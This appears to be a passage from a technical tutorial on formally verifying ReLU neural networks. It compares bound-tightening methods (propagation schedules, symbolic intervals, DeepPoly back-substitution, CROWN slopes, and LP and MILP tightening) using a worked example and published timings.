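The program has two unknowns per variable and, in the compact version from 2012, about two constraints per non-zero coefficient. For the linear equations of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 1,200 unknowns and 27,000 constraints. The program covers only linear constraints, so a verifier would have to add relaxations for the unfixed ReLUs and build a new program when those relaxations change.

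In the 2010 experiments, iterated propagation took 394 seconds in total on 172 optimisation problems, while the linear programs took 9 seconds, excluding the time to build them. Slow convergence explains only part of this difference. Propagation spent 218 of the 394 seconds on two rounds of one very large problem. It spent about 80 seconds on three problems that showed clear signs of not converging, including one that ran for 321 rounds. Iterated propagation was still faster than the linear programs on 43% of the problems.

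The linear program is less reliable for proving UNSAT, because the theorem guarantees the correct limit only if the limit isn't empty. Of the 16 infeasible test problems in the 2012 paper, iteration detected infeasibility in six and the linear program in five.

Even the exact limit may be looser than the bound from a linear program that maximises a single variable. When ReLUs 1 and 2 are both inactive, the solver gets no bound tighter than x1 ≤ 1 from the original rows, however often it applies them, while maximising x1 over both rows together gives x1 ≤ 0. But this requires two linear programs per variable instead of one for all variables.

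### The schedules of Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex processes one row after every pivot and the whole tableau every few thousand pivots, so the full rounds add little work. If a full round happens every 3,000 pivots, the single-row steps process 3,000 rows between rounds, and each round adds the 305 rows of an ACAS Xu tableau, or about 10%. One drawback is that the schedule counts pivots rather than splits, so the solver can pass through many search states between full rounds when each state needs only a few pivots. Katz and colleagues describe the schedule as a heuristic and don't compare it with others.

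Marabou 2.0 runs its main tightening steps during preprocessing and at each new search state. The 60-fold preprocessing speed-up that Wu and colleagues report came from a better data structure, so it presumably makes each round faster without reducing the number of rounds a slowly converging query needs.

During the search, DeepPoly's bounds improve from one state to the next, as each split gives the analysis a smaller region to work with.

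Wu and colleagues don't publish the tolerances, round limits or frequencies that Marabou uses. These values are in Marabou's configuration source and can differ between versions, so anyone who tunes them should read the file for their own build and record the version with any timings.

For general optimisation there is a direct comparison of schedules. Belotti and colleagues tested three of them in 2012 in Couenne, an open-source solver for non-convex problems. Couenne normally runs up to five rounds of propagation per search node. One alternative solved the limit program at every node instead, and the other ran up to three rounds per node and solved the program at every fifth node. On the 415 problems that all three versions finished, the total times were:

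| Schedule | All problems (s) | Mixed-integer linear problems (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds per node | 72,095 | 17,016 |
| Limit program at every node | 50,074 | 13,186 |
| Three rounds, program every fifth node | 44,880 | 25,592 |

The mixed schedule was the fastest overall but the slowest on mixed-integer linear problems, which are the closest to ReLU verification of the problem types tested. These results suggest that a setting tuned on one kind of problem can do badly on another, but they don't show which schedule suits a neural network verifier.

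### Choosing a tolerance and a round limit

A common approach is to stop at saturation, when another round changes no bound by more than a set tolerance. The bounds may still be far from their limit at that point. For example, if the constraints are x = y and x = 0.9y, and both upper bounds start at 1, the remaining distance to the limit is always nine times the last gain. If 0.999 replaces 0.9, the distance is 999 times the last gain, so a tolerance of 0.01 would stop the process after one round, with the upper bound at 0.999 and the true value at 0. Gains can also grow again after a small one, as Belotti and colleagues point out.

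The measure of change also matters. Belotti and colleagues add up the widths of all ranges, but a few very wide ranges can dominate the total. Octeract, a commercial optimisation solver, uses the volume of the box, and its documentation for *FBBT MAX ITERATIONS* lists a required improvement factor of 0.999. Volume works poorly for ReLU networks because once any ReLU is fixed as inactive, its output has the range [0, 0], and the volume of the whole box is zero from then on.

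For a verifier, it also matters whether a bound reaches zero. Raising the lower bound of b5 from −0.5 to 0 fixes ReLU 5, but lowering its upper bound from 3.5 to 2.5 does not, even though the change is larger. A verifier can count newly fixed ReLUs and stop tightening after a round that fixes none. In the example with 2.01, it would stop after the second round and leave the rest to simplex. However, tighter bounds can also shrink the triangles enough to close a search state without fixing any ReLU, and the count ignores this.

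A round limit protects against slow convergence whichever measure the solver uses. Octeract's *CP_MAX_ITERATIONS* option defaults to five passes per node, the same number as in Couenne. According to Octeract's documentation, more passes can reduce both speed and numerical correctness. It makes sense to allow many rounds at the root and only a few further down, because bounds derived at the root hold in every search state, while those derived below a split last only until the solver backtracks.

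### Where to put the expensive steps

Running the fast steps first leaves less work for the slow ones. Monfroy (1998), in *Chaotic Iteration for Polynomial Constraints*, used this order for constraints over real numbers and reports better overall performance. In a verifier, row tightening and interval propagation can fix the phase of some ReLUs before the solver runs a linear program for each remaining one, and the tighter bounds also shrink the triangle relaxations in those programs. The fast steps don't have to converge first. If they tighten bounds by only 0.01 per round, it is better to move on to the linear programs.

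Verifiers often run their slowest tightening steps only at the root, as Shmuel and Katz do with joint bounds on several neurons, because repeating them after every split can take far longer. For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks and took 395,000 seconds. An extra one-second step would have added 41 seconds if it ran once per network. Running it after every split would have added about 1.5 million seconds, nearly four times the original total, unless it also prevented most of the splits.

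A solver can tighten bounds at some states instead of only at the root or at every state. Couenne's mixed schedule runs the expensive step at every fifth node. A solver can also apply the step to fewer variables. FICO's *GLOBALPRESOLVEOBBT* setting, which controls tightening by linear programs in a commercial optimiser, ranges from none of the variables to all of them. Its lowest active level covers roughly the square root of the number of variables, which would be about 25 of the 610 in an ACAS Xu network.

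To spot a bad setting, the log should record five things for each tightening call: the number of rounds, the largest change in the last round, the number of newly fixed ReLUs, the time taken and the reason for stopping. The patterns to look for are these:

| Setting | Signs of too little tightening | Signs of too much tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Most calls stop after one round, and the same bounds move by similar amounts in the next call | Calls run for dozens of rounds with steadily shrinking gains and fix no ReLUs |
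| Round limit | Calls stop at the limit although their last round still fixed ReLUs | A few calls run for hundreds of rounds and take most of the tightening time |
| Cheap steps before expensive ones | The expensive step still processes nearly every ReLU deep in the tree, and many of its results match what a cheap round would give | Cheap rounds continue with tiny gains, and the expensive step then makes a large improvement at once |
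| Expensive steps at the root only | The root call fixes many ReLUs, but calls after splits fix almost none and branches keep getting deeper | With the step running at every state, the solver handles far fewer states per second and the tree hardly shrinks |

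## Symbolic intervals and DeepPoly back-substitution

At the root of the running query, no tableau row gives b4 an upper bound below 0.5, because the rows do not capture how f1 and f2 depend on the same inputs. Symbolic methods preserve this dependence by giving each neuron lower and upper linear expressions in the inputs and computing numerical bounds from them. The expressions are exact until they reach an unfixed ReLU, and the methods differ mainly in how they continue past it.

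### What linear expressions preserve

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) starts with a network in which one neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum. For x in [0, 1], interval propagation adds [0, 2] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 2]. If each neuron's value is kept as an expression in x, the sum is 2x − x = x, so the range is [0, 1].

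Their second example is a toy steering network with a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, both always positive, and the output is the first minus the second, which simplifies to x + 2y. The property requires an output of at most 20. Interval propagation gives [0, 22], which is too loose to prove the property. Bounding x + 2y directly gives [6, 16], which is tight enough.

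A weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear. To get a neuron's upper expression, the method multiplies positive weights by the upper expressions of the previous layer and negative weights by the lower ones. For the lower expression, it swaps the two.

In the running example, b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2 and f3 = x1 + x2 + 2 hold exactly, the last because ReLU 3 is active. But ReLUs 1 and 2 are unfixed, so no linear expression equals f1 or f2 over the whole input region.

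### Replacing an unfixed ReLU with numbers

ReluVal, the tool from the same paper, drops the expressions of an unfixed ReLU. Its lower expression becomes 0 and its upper expression becomes that expression's maximum over the inputs. (In deeper layers, where a neuron's two expressions can differ, ReluVal keeps the upper one if it is positive over the whole input region.)

This tightens no bounds at the root of the running query. With f1 and f2 back to [0, 2], b4 and b6 keep their interval bounds. The bound on b5 still contains the exact expression for f3, but f1 no longer contributes an x1 + x2 term that could cancel with it, so b5 also stays at [−0.5, 3.5].

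The expressions become useful after splits. Once ReLUs 1 and 2 are active, b4 = 2·x1 − 3.5 and b6 = 2·x1 − 2.5, so b4 and b6 are negative and y = 0. The proof takes two splits and three leaves with symbolic intervals, compared with four splits and five leaves for plain intervals with triangles.

ReluVal divides input ranges in half instead of splitting on ReLUs. Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals cut the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals, and that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The speedup compares whole tools, so it also reflects the input bisection and ReluVal's use of several processor cores.

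### Parallel lines

The same group's next tool, Neurify, keeps linear expressions for unfixed ReLUs too. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the ReLU between two lines. When a neuron's lower and upper expressions coincide, as in the first layer, the lines are parallel:

u/(u − l)·b ≤ f ≤ u/(u − l)·(b − l).

The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. In deeper layers, the two expressions can have different ranges, in which case the slopes also differ.

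For ReLU 1 the bounds are 0.5 b1 ≤ f1 ≤ 0.5 b1 + 1, and the same holds for ReLU 2. Adding the upper lines gives

b4 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 − 3.5 = x1 − 1.5 ≤ −0.5.

The x2 terms cancel, and ReLU 4 is fixed as inactive without a split. The same calculation gives b6 ≤ x1 − 0.5 ≤ 0.5. For b5, the lower line gives

b5 ≥ 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 + x2 + 2) + 1.5 = 0.5,

so ReLU 5 is active. With the upper line, b5 ≤ 1.5, and [0.5, 1.5] is the exact range.

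But some lower bounds get worse. The lower lines give b4 ≥ x1 − 3.5 ≥ −4.5, while plain intervals give −3.5. The difference arises because the line f1 ≥ 0.5 b1 allows f1 to be as low as −1. A solver that keeps the tighter of its old and new bounds is unaffected, but a tool that relies on the expressions alone would get the looser bound.

Wang and colleagues justify these lines by proving that their largest vertical distance from the ReLU, −l·u/(u − l), is the smallest possible. They report that the relaxation removes on average 59.64% more overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

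### DeepPoly's single lower line

DeepPoly uses the same upper line but picks the lower one differently. The triangle relaxation has two lower edges, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, and DeepPoly keeps only one of them per ReLU (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). Keeping both would make the number of expressions grow exponentially. If f1 and f2 each have two lower edges, the sum f1 + f2 has four lower expressions, and a sum of p such terms has 2ᵖ.

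DeepPoly chooses the edge that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line. The area is u(u − l)/2 for f ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for f ≥ b, so DeepPoly uses f ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and f ≥ b otherwise. ReLUs 1 and 2 both have bounds [−2, 2], so the areas are equal and DeepPoly uses f ≥ 0.

This improves the lower bounds on b4 and b6 but loses the result for b5. With f1 ≥ 0,

b5 ≥ 0 − 0.5(x1 + x2 + 2) + 1.5 = 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2) ≥ −0.5,

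and ReLU 5 remains unfixed.

| Method | b4 | b5 | b6 | Fixed in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, ReluVal | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 3.5] | [−2.5, 1.5] | none |
| Neurify's lines | [−4.5, −0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [−3.5, 0.5] | 4 and 5 |
| DeepPoly | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | 4 |
| Exact range | [−3.5, −1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, −0.5] | 4, 5 and 6 |

Neither relaxation dominates the other. The area criterion doesn't predict the result either, since for ReLU 1 Neurify's parallelogram has area −l·u = 4, the same as DeepPoly's triangle. In general, Neurify's area is at least as large as DeepPoly's, and its largest error is no larger. For a ReLU with bounds [−1, 3], the areas are 3 for Neurify and 2 for DeepPoly, while the largest errors are 0.75 and 1. The next layer's bounds depend on whether the terms in the chosen line cancel with those of other neurons, and neither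 area nor largest error takes that layer's weights into account.

### Back-substitution step by step

ReluVal and Neurify work forward and express each new layer directly in the inputs. DeepPoly starts at the neuron it wants to bound and works backward. For an upper bound it proceeds as follows:

1. Write b as the weighted sum of the previous layer's post-activations.
2. Replace each f with a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each f with a negative coefficient by its lower line. For a fixed ReLU both lines are exact, f = b or f = 0.
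3. Replace each b in the result by its own weighted sum from the layer before, and combine like terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain, then use the upper bounds of inputs with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of the others.

The procedure for a lower bound is the same, except that the two lines in step 2 are swapped, as are the two input bounds in step 4. The lines depend on l and u, so the analysis must finish one layer before it starts on the next.

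For b4, the expressions are f1 + f2 − 3.5, then 0.5 b1 + 0.5 b2 − 1.5, then x1 − 1.5. A forward pass with the same lines gives the same result because the first-layer pre-activations are exact. The order begins to matter one layer later, for example when bounding the difference b6 − b4, which is always exactly 1. A forward pass has already computed b6 ≤ x1 − 0.5 and b4 ≥ −3.5, so it bounds the difference above by x1 + 3, which is at most 4. Back-substitution first writes the difference in terms of f1 and f2, which cancel before either is relaxed, so its upper bound is 1.

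Back-substitution also helps with properties that compare two outputs. In Singh and colleagues' example network, one output lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2], so the ranges overlap and don't show which output is larger. Treating the first output minus the second as an extra neuron and back-substituting bounds the difference to [1, 4], which proves that the first output is always larger.

Substituting all the way to the inputs doesn't always give the tightest bound. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same example but breaks the tie in the area rule the other way, choosing f ≥ b. For the sum of the two first-layer neurons, substitution down to the inputs then gives a lower bound of −2, while the numerical bounds of the previous layer give 0. The paper's implementation therefore evaluates the expression at every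 layer during back-substitution and keeps the tightest value.

### Tuning the slope

The lower bounds in DeepPoly and Neurify are special cases of f ≥ α·b, which holds for any α between 0 and 1 because α·b is at most 0 when b is negative and at most b when b is positive. DeepPoly uses α = 0 or 1, and Neurify uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. A larger α makes the bound tighter for positive b and looser for negative b, so no value is best for every b. The upper line needs no tuning, because every other valid upper line lies on or above it between l and u.

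With a free slope for ReLU 1, the lower bound on b5 becomes

b5 ≥ (α − 0.5)(x1 + x2) + 0.5 ≥ 0.5 − 2·|α − 0.5|.

At both α = 0 and α = 1 this is −0.5, so breaking DeepPoly's tie the other way wouldn't help. Any α from 0.25 to 0.75 fixes ReLU 5. For b4, the lower bound is −3.5 minus twice the larger of the slopes of ReLUs 1 and 2, so the best slope there is 0. A verifier can use a different slope for each bound it computes, because every choice is sound.

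CROWN introduced this freedom in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It lets each neuron have its own bounding lines and treats the earlier method Fast-Lin, whose relaxation resembles Neurify's, as a special case. A later version, α-CROWN, optimises the slopes. Verifiers typically do this with gradient descent, according to *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025). On b5, starting from α = 0, the bound rises by 2 for each unit of α, so raising α to 0.25 is enough to fix the phase. The solver can stop after any step and still have a valid bound, but each step requires another back-substitution.

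Work on Marabou also uses tunable slopes. Shmuel and Katz, who also compute joint bounds on several neurons, choose one set of slopes by minimising the volume of the input region that the resulting output bounds allow. This selects the slopes for the property as a whole, whereas DeepPoly's area rule considers one ReLU at a time.

### Cost by depth and width

Singh and colleagues give a running time of O(N²·L) for one neuron, where N is the largest layer width and L the number of layers, because each step multiplies a row of coefficients by a weight matrix. A layer has up to N such rows. Zhong and colleagues give O(k·N³) for the k-th layer and O(n²·N³) for the full analysis of n layers. The analysis therefore takes about four times as long when the depth doubles and about eight times as long when the width doubles. For interval propagation, the corresponding factors are two and four.

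For an ACAS Xu network, back-substituting for all layers takes about 2.8 million multiplications for both directions, roughly 100 times the 26,000 that interval propagation needs. A forward symbolic pass needs only about 130,000 because each expression has five coefficients, one per input. That advantage disappears for image classifiers, where each expression may have hundreds or thousands of coefficients.

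The quadratic factor becomes a serious problem on deep networks. Zhong and colleagues found that DeepPoly took around 40 hours on a CPU to analyse a single image with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Their tool, BBPoly, shortens the substitution by dividing the network into blocks and storing, for each block, expressions that relate its last layer directly to its first. Later substitutions can then cross a block in one step. BBPoly can also stop after a set number of steps and use the numerical bounds at that point. With these changes, it analysed networks of up to a million neurons in about an hour per image.

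Both shortcuts can loosen the bounds. In the paper's small example, jumping across a block raises an output's upper bound from 5.5 to 6. Singh and colleagues had already suggested the second shortcut, along with a finer-grained one that runs the complete substitution only for selected neurons.

### Using the bounds inside the search

Back-substitution relies on the layered structure that Marabou infers from the constraints, so a user can build a query by hand without describing the layers. Wu and colleagues give the example of Decima, a job scheduler based on a graph neural network, which is hard to store in the usual file format. Its users wrote out the constraints themselves, and Marabou inferred a feed-forward structure with connections that skip layers.

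If the inference fails and Marabou skips the layer-based analyses, the search can still reach a correct answer through row tightening, the ReLU rules and case splits, but without using the correlations that back-substitution finds. On the running query, ReLU 4 would then stay unfixed at the root. On a large network, the main symptom may be a slow run, so anyone who writes constraints by hand should check that the layer-based analysis has started.

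When the inference succeeds, each split changes the input to the next analysis. If ReLU 1 becomes active, f1 = b1 replaces its two lines; if it becomes inactive, f1 = 0 does. DeepPoly can then compute tighter bounds for all later layers, but not for earlier ones, because it bounds each neuron using only what comes before it. A split on ReLU 6 therefore leaves DeepPoly's bounds on b1 to b5 unchanged, although row tightening used the same split to restrict the inputs.

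DeepPoly also ignores part of what a split implies. With ReLU 1 active, b5 is exactly 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5. The split requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so b5 is at least 0.5. But step 4 uses the full input ranges, including x1 = x2 = −1, and returns −0.5. Some verifiers, such as β-CROWN, correct this by using multipliers to add the split constraints to the bound. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β·b1 from a lower bound keeps it valid, because b1 ≥ 0 in this branch. With β = 0.5, the x1 and x2 terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.5.

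Feeding the results back to the rest of the solver can achieve more than either method does alone. On the running query, DeepPoly's root bounds make ReLU 4 inactive, so f4 = 0, and y ≥ 0.25 now requires f6 ≥ 0.25. The row and ReLU rules continue from there:

1. ReLU 6 is active with b6 ≥ 0.25, so its row gives f1 ≥ 0.75 and f2 ≥ 0.75, and ReLUs 1 and 2 are active.
2. The first-layer rows then limit x2 to [−0.25, 0.25], and b1 and b2 to at most 1.25.
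3. The row for b6 now gives b6 ≤ 1.25 + 1.25 − 2.5 = 0, a contradiction.

The query is UNSAT without any splits. Row tightening on the original equations needs one split, and DeepPoly with triangle relaxations still needs two. Marabou implements both techniques.

### Skipping neurons whose phase is already known

Once a verifier has proved that a ReLU is active or inactive, a tighter bound on its input no longer changes the ReLU's linear description. Kouvaros and colleagues use this to shorten back-substitution. Their method first runs a forward symbolic pass, which gives every neuron rough expressions in terms of the network's inputs. It then back-substitutes only for the neurons that this pass has not proved active or inactive.

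The new step occurs during the substitution. Once a layer's expressions are written in terms of an earlier layer, the method can insert the earlier layer's forward expressions to express the bounds directly in terms of the inputs. The resulting bounds are usually tighter than those of the forward pass but looser than those of a complete substitution. If they already fix a neuron's phase, the method drops that neuron from the substitution and continues with the rest.

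The jump takes time, so a heuristic decides when to try it. The heuristic uses the numerical bounds of the layer reached to count how many neurons will certainly be dropped, and compares the work this saves with the work of the jump. With more inputs, more neurons must be dropped to make the jump worthwhile. For the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, the first possible jump takes 50·50·5 = 12,500 multiplications and each dropped neuron saves about 10,250, so dropping two neurons is enough. With 784 inputs, as for a small image in which every pixel can vary, the same jump would have to drop about 40 of the 50 neurons.

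Kouvaros and colleagues accordingly tested perturbations with few parameters, such as a change in brightness or a smooth variation of light across the image (a bias field). These are some of their times for single back-substitution passes over each set of queries:

| Network | Perturbation size | Standard (s) | With skipping (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO, brightness | 10⁻⁴ | 3,016 | 1,470 | −51% |
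| TinyYOLO, brightness | 10⁻⁵ | 426 | 418 | −2% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 10⁻² | 34,374 | 33,572 | −2% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 10⁻⁵ | 11,643 | 7,152 | −39% |
| ResNet34, brightness | 10⁻⁵ | 46,238 | 29,866 | −35% |
| CIFAR network, bias field | 10⁻³ | 329 | 277 | −16% |
| CIFAR network, bias field | 10⁻² | 1,114 | 1,316 | +18% |
| CIFAR network, bias field | 6·10⁻² | 1,708 | 1,883 | +10% |

The method helps most at intermediate difficulty. With large perturbations, the bounds are so loose that few neurons can be skipped, and the extra work is wasted. At the perturbation size used in the 2022 verification competition (last row), the method is slower and neither version verifies any of the 72 queries. With very small perturbations, the forward pass can fix most neurons by itself, leaving little to skip. Network size alone doesn't predict the benefit. The paper describes the gains on small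 models as slight, but its largest gain is on TinyYOLO, the smallest network tested.

The heuristic accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the gain on ResNet18 falls from 39% to 5%, and ResNet34 shows no meaningful gain at any perturbation size.

Kouvaros and colleagues also built the method into Venus, a verifier that splits on ReLUs and can therefore give definite answers. For ResNet18 at the smallest perturbation, the total time fell by 25%, from 9,243 to 6,915 seconds (the paper reports 27.29%). On the CIFAR network, the largest reduction was 16.5%, and the time increased slightly at two of the four perturbation sizes.

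They did not test the method in Marabou, where their claim that it loses no precision would need a qualification. The claim holds for the linear description of the network, which doesn't use the numerical bounds of fixed neurons. A simplex-based solver does use them, since row tightening applies to every variable in a row. If the method drops a neuron as soon as it proves b ≥ 0, the solver may miss a tighter bound, such as b ≥ 0.5, that a complete substitution would have found and that could have helped tighten another row.

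## Solving a linear or integer program for each neuron

DeepPoly must pick one of the two lower edges of each triangle before it is clear which will give the better bound. A linear program (LP) can use both at once, and a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can also encode ReLUs exactly. Tightening bounds with such programs comes from general optimisation, where it is called optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT). Solvers in that field have their own rules for filtering and ordering the programs. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from back-substitution, but each neuron requires two solves, one for each bound.

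### The procedure

The verifier works through the layers in order:

1. Bound the first layer with interval propagation. This is already exact, because the inputs vary independently.
2. For each unfixed neuron in the next layer, minimise and maximise b subject to the constraints of all earlier layers.
3. Update l and u, and fix the ReLU if its bounds now allow only one phase.
4. Build the triangles for this layer from the new bounds and move on to the next layer.

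The program for a neuron can leave out later layers, as *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) points out, so the programs start small and grow with depth. All programs for one layer differ only in the objective, so simplex can start each one from the previous solution.

For b6 in the running network, the upper-bound LP is to maximise f1 + f2 − 2.5 subject to

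- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2
- f1 ≥ 0, f1 ≥ b1 and f1 ≤ 0.5 b1 + 1
- f2 ≥ 0, f2 ≥ b2 and f2 ≤ 0.5 b2 + 1

The maximum is 0.5, for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with f1 = f2 = 1.5. DeepPoly gave the same bound, so ReLU 6 stays unfixed.

The LP does better on b5, which equals f1 − 0.5 b1 + 0.5. The constraint f1 ≥ 0 gives b5 ≥ 0.5 when b1 is negative, and f1 ≥ b1 gives b5 ≥ 0.5 when b1 is positive, so b5 ≥ 0.5 everywhere and ReLU 5 is active. DeepPoly needs a tuned slope to get the same bound.

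Updating the bounds after each layer matters as much as solving the LPs. With interval bounds in the triangles of ReLUs 4 and 6, an LP over the whole network gives y ≤ 1.5. The second-layer LPs give b4 ≤ −0.5 and b6 ≤ 0.5. With these bounds, f4 is zero, the upper edge of the triangle for ReLU 6 becomes f6 ≤ (b6 + 2.5)/6, and the LP over the whole network gives y ≤ 0.5, which is still too high to exclude y ≥ 0.25.

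An ACAS Xu network has 250 ReLUs after the first hidden layer, so a full pass takes up to 500 solves, two for each ReLU. A full pass is therefore better suited to the root of the search than to every search state.

### Keeping ReLUs exact with a binary variable

A mixed-integer program can represent an unfixed ReLU exactly with one extra variable z, which is 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase:

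f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·z, f ≤ b − l·(1 − z), z ∈ {0, 1}.

If z = 0, the third constraint forces f = 0, and f ≥ b then requires b ≤ 0. The fourth becomes f ≤ b − l, which always holds because b − l is at least 0. If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints give f = b, and the third becomes f ≤ u, which always holds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves the equivalence this way. The encoding is called big-M because l and u serve as the large constants, traditionally written M, that switch a constraint off. It was still the most popular encoding for ReLU networks in September 2026, according to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026).

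A MILP solver first relaxes z to any value between 0 and 1. For a given b, f is largest when the two upper limits meet, at z = (b − l)/(u − l), where it lies on the upper edge of the triangle. So the solver starts from the same relaxation as LP tightening and improves on it by branching on the z variables.

Loose values of l and u don't change the MILP's exact answer, but they weaken this starting relaxation, so the solver has to branch more. Some early verifiers used a single constant M = max(−l, u) in place of both bounds. For ReLU 6, with bounds [−2.5, 0.5], M is 2.5. At b6 = 0.5, the relaxation then allows f6 up to 1.5, while the separate bounds allow only 0.5. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the constants from interval propagation typically grow exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the problem worse in deeper networks.

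In the running network, maximising b6 with ReLUs 1 and 2 exact gives −0.5, the true maximum, so ReLU 6 is inactive. ReLU 4 is also inactive, so y = 0 and the query is UNSAT without a case split by the verifier. The MILP solver does split cases internally, though. If it branches on z1 first, the inactive case gives −0.5, but the active case still allows 0.5, at x1 = x2 = 1 with f1 = 2 and f2 = 1. It must then branch on z2 in the active case, so the proof has two splits and three leaves.

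Tightening with exact ReLUs therefore moves part of the search into the MILP solver. This helps because the solver splits on ReLUs in a smaller problem, and the resulting bound holds throughout the verifier's search tree. For neurons in the last layers, however, the problem is hardly smaller, and computing a single bound can be about as hard as solving the original query.

### The limit of relaxing one ReLU at a time

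The LP stops at 0.5 for b6 because no convex region for a single ReLU can exclude the LP's solution without also excluding a true input-output pair. The solution has b1 = 1 and f1 = 1.5, which lies on the line segment between (−2, 0) and (2, 2). Both endpoints are true input-output pairs of ReLU 1, so any convex region that contains them also contains every point between them. The same holds for ReLU 2.

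Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large family of verifiers cannot get tighter bounds than a full pass of LP tightening. The family includes DeepPoly, CROWN, Neurify and methods that solve the dual of the relaxed problem.

To find out how much the limit costs, Salman and colleagues ran the full LP pass on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, for a total of more than 22 CPU-years. They measured the share of MNIST test images (handwritten digits) for which a method could not rule out a misclassification. These are results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways:

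| Training | Largest pixel change | Attack succeeds | MILP, one-hour limit | LP pass | Faster greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The LP pass beats the greedy method in every row, but on the first two networks it closes only a small part of the gap to the attack. The MILP has no such limit, but it often runs out of time, so it still leaves a wide gap there. On the third network, which was trained with the greedy method's relaxation, all the methods come close to the exact answer. How a network was trained can matter more than the choice between an LP and a faster method.

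The limit applies only to relaxations that relate f to b alone, not to every relaxation that handles one neuron at a time. A neuron's b is a weighted sum, and a relaxation can relate f directly to the terms of that sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit with a tighter relaxation that still handles each neuron separately. On the running network, f1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds for every allowed input, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, f2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives f1 + f2 ≤ 2, so an LP with these constraints proves b6 ≤ −0.5 without any binary variables.

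### Cheap bounds first

A verifier rarely needs the tightest bounding method for every neuron. Tjeng and colleagues apply their methods to each neuron from fastest to slowest and stop as soon as a bound fixes the neuron's phase. They call this progressive tightening. Their verifier used interval propagation, then LPs, and used a MILP only for the final query.

They also measured what happens without it and without two other features. The test network was a small convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify. Times are means per image:

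| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the final MILP (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| LPs for every neuron from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Bounds computed for all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| One constant M in place of l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

These figures date from 2017 to 2019. Progressive tightening halved the total time, a useful gain but a modest one compared with those from the other two features. In the third row, the verifier computes one set of bounds for all valid images and reuses it (the table excludes the initial hour of computation). These bounds are much looser than bounds for small changes to a single image, and the final MILP takes about 700 times as long. In the last row, which uses a single constant, computing the bounds takes more than a thousand times as long, presumably because the weaker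 relaxation leaves more neurons unfixed and makes each LP harder.

On average, only 121 of the test network's 4,804 ReLUs remained unfixed. Another network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 unfixed ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that the number of unfixed ReLUs predicts solving time better than the total number does.

In the running example, each successive method takes more computation and fixes one more ReLU. Interval propagation fixes ReLU 3, DeepPoly adds ReLU 4, an LP adds ReLU 5 and a MILP adds ReLU 6. No method can fix ReLUs 1 and 2 at the root, because each is active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others.

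### Solves to skip or cut short

Sampling can identify neurons like ReLUs 1 and 2 in advance. Two forward passes give b1 = 2 at x1 = x2 = 1 and b1 = −2 at x1 = x2 = −1, so no correct bound computed from the input constraints can fix ReLU 1. Plate and colleagues collect similar statistics from a batch of sampled inputs, but use them to compress networks.

If all samples agree on the sign of a neuron's input, only one of the two solves could fix its phase. Every sample gives a positive b5 and a negative b6, so only a better lower bound can help for b5, and only a better upper bound for b6. If the verifier applies intervals, DeepPoly and sampling first, it needs two LPs and one MILP for the running network. Solving two LPs for each of the five ReLUs that intervals leave unfixed would take ten LPs.

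Skipping the solve for a neuron that takes both phases can miss a tighter bound that would shrink its triangle relaxation, so the neuron may be worth an LP but probably not a MILP. Samples also have to satisfy the constraints of the current search state, including its splits. They don't show how tight a bound can be if it also uses the output condition, as in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019), because such bounds only have to hold for counterexamples.

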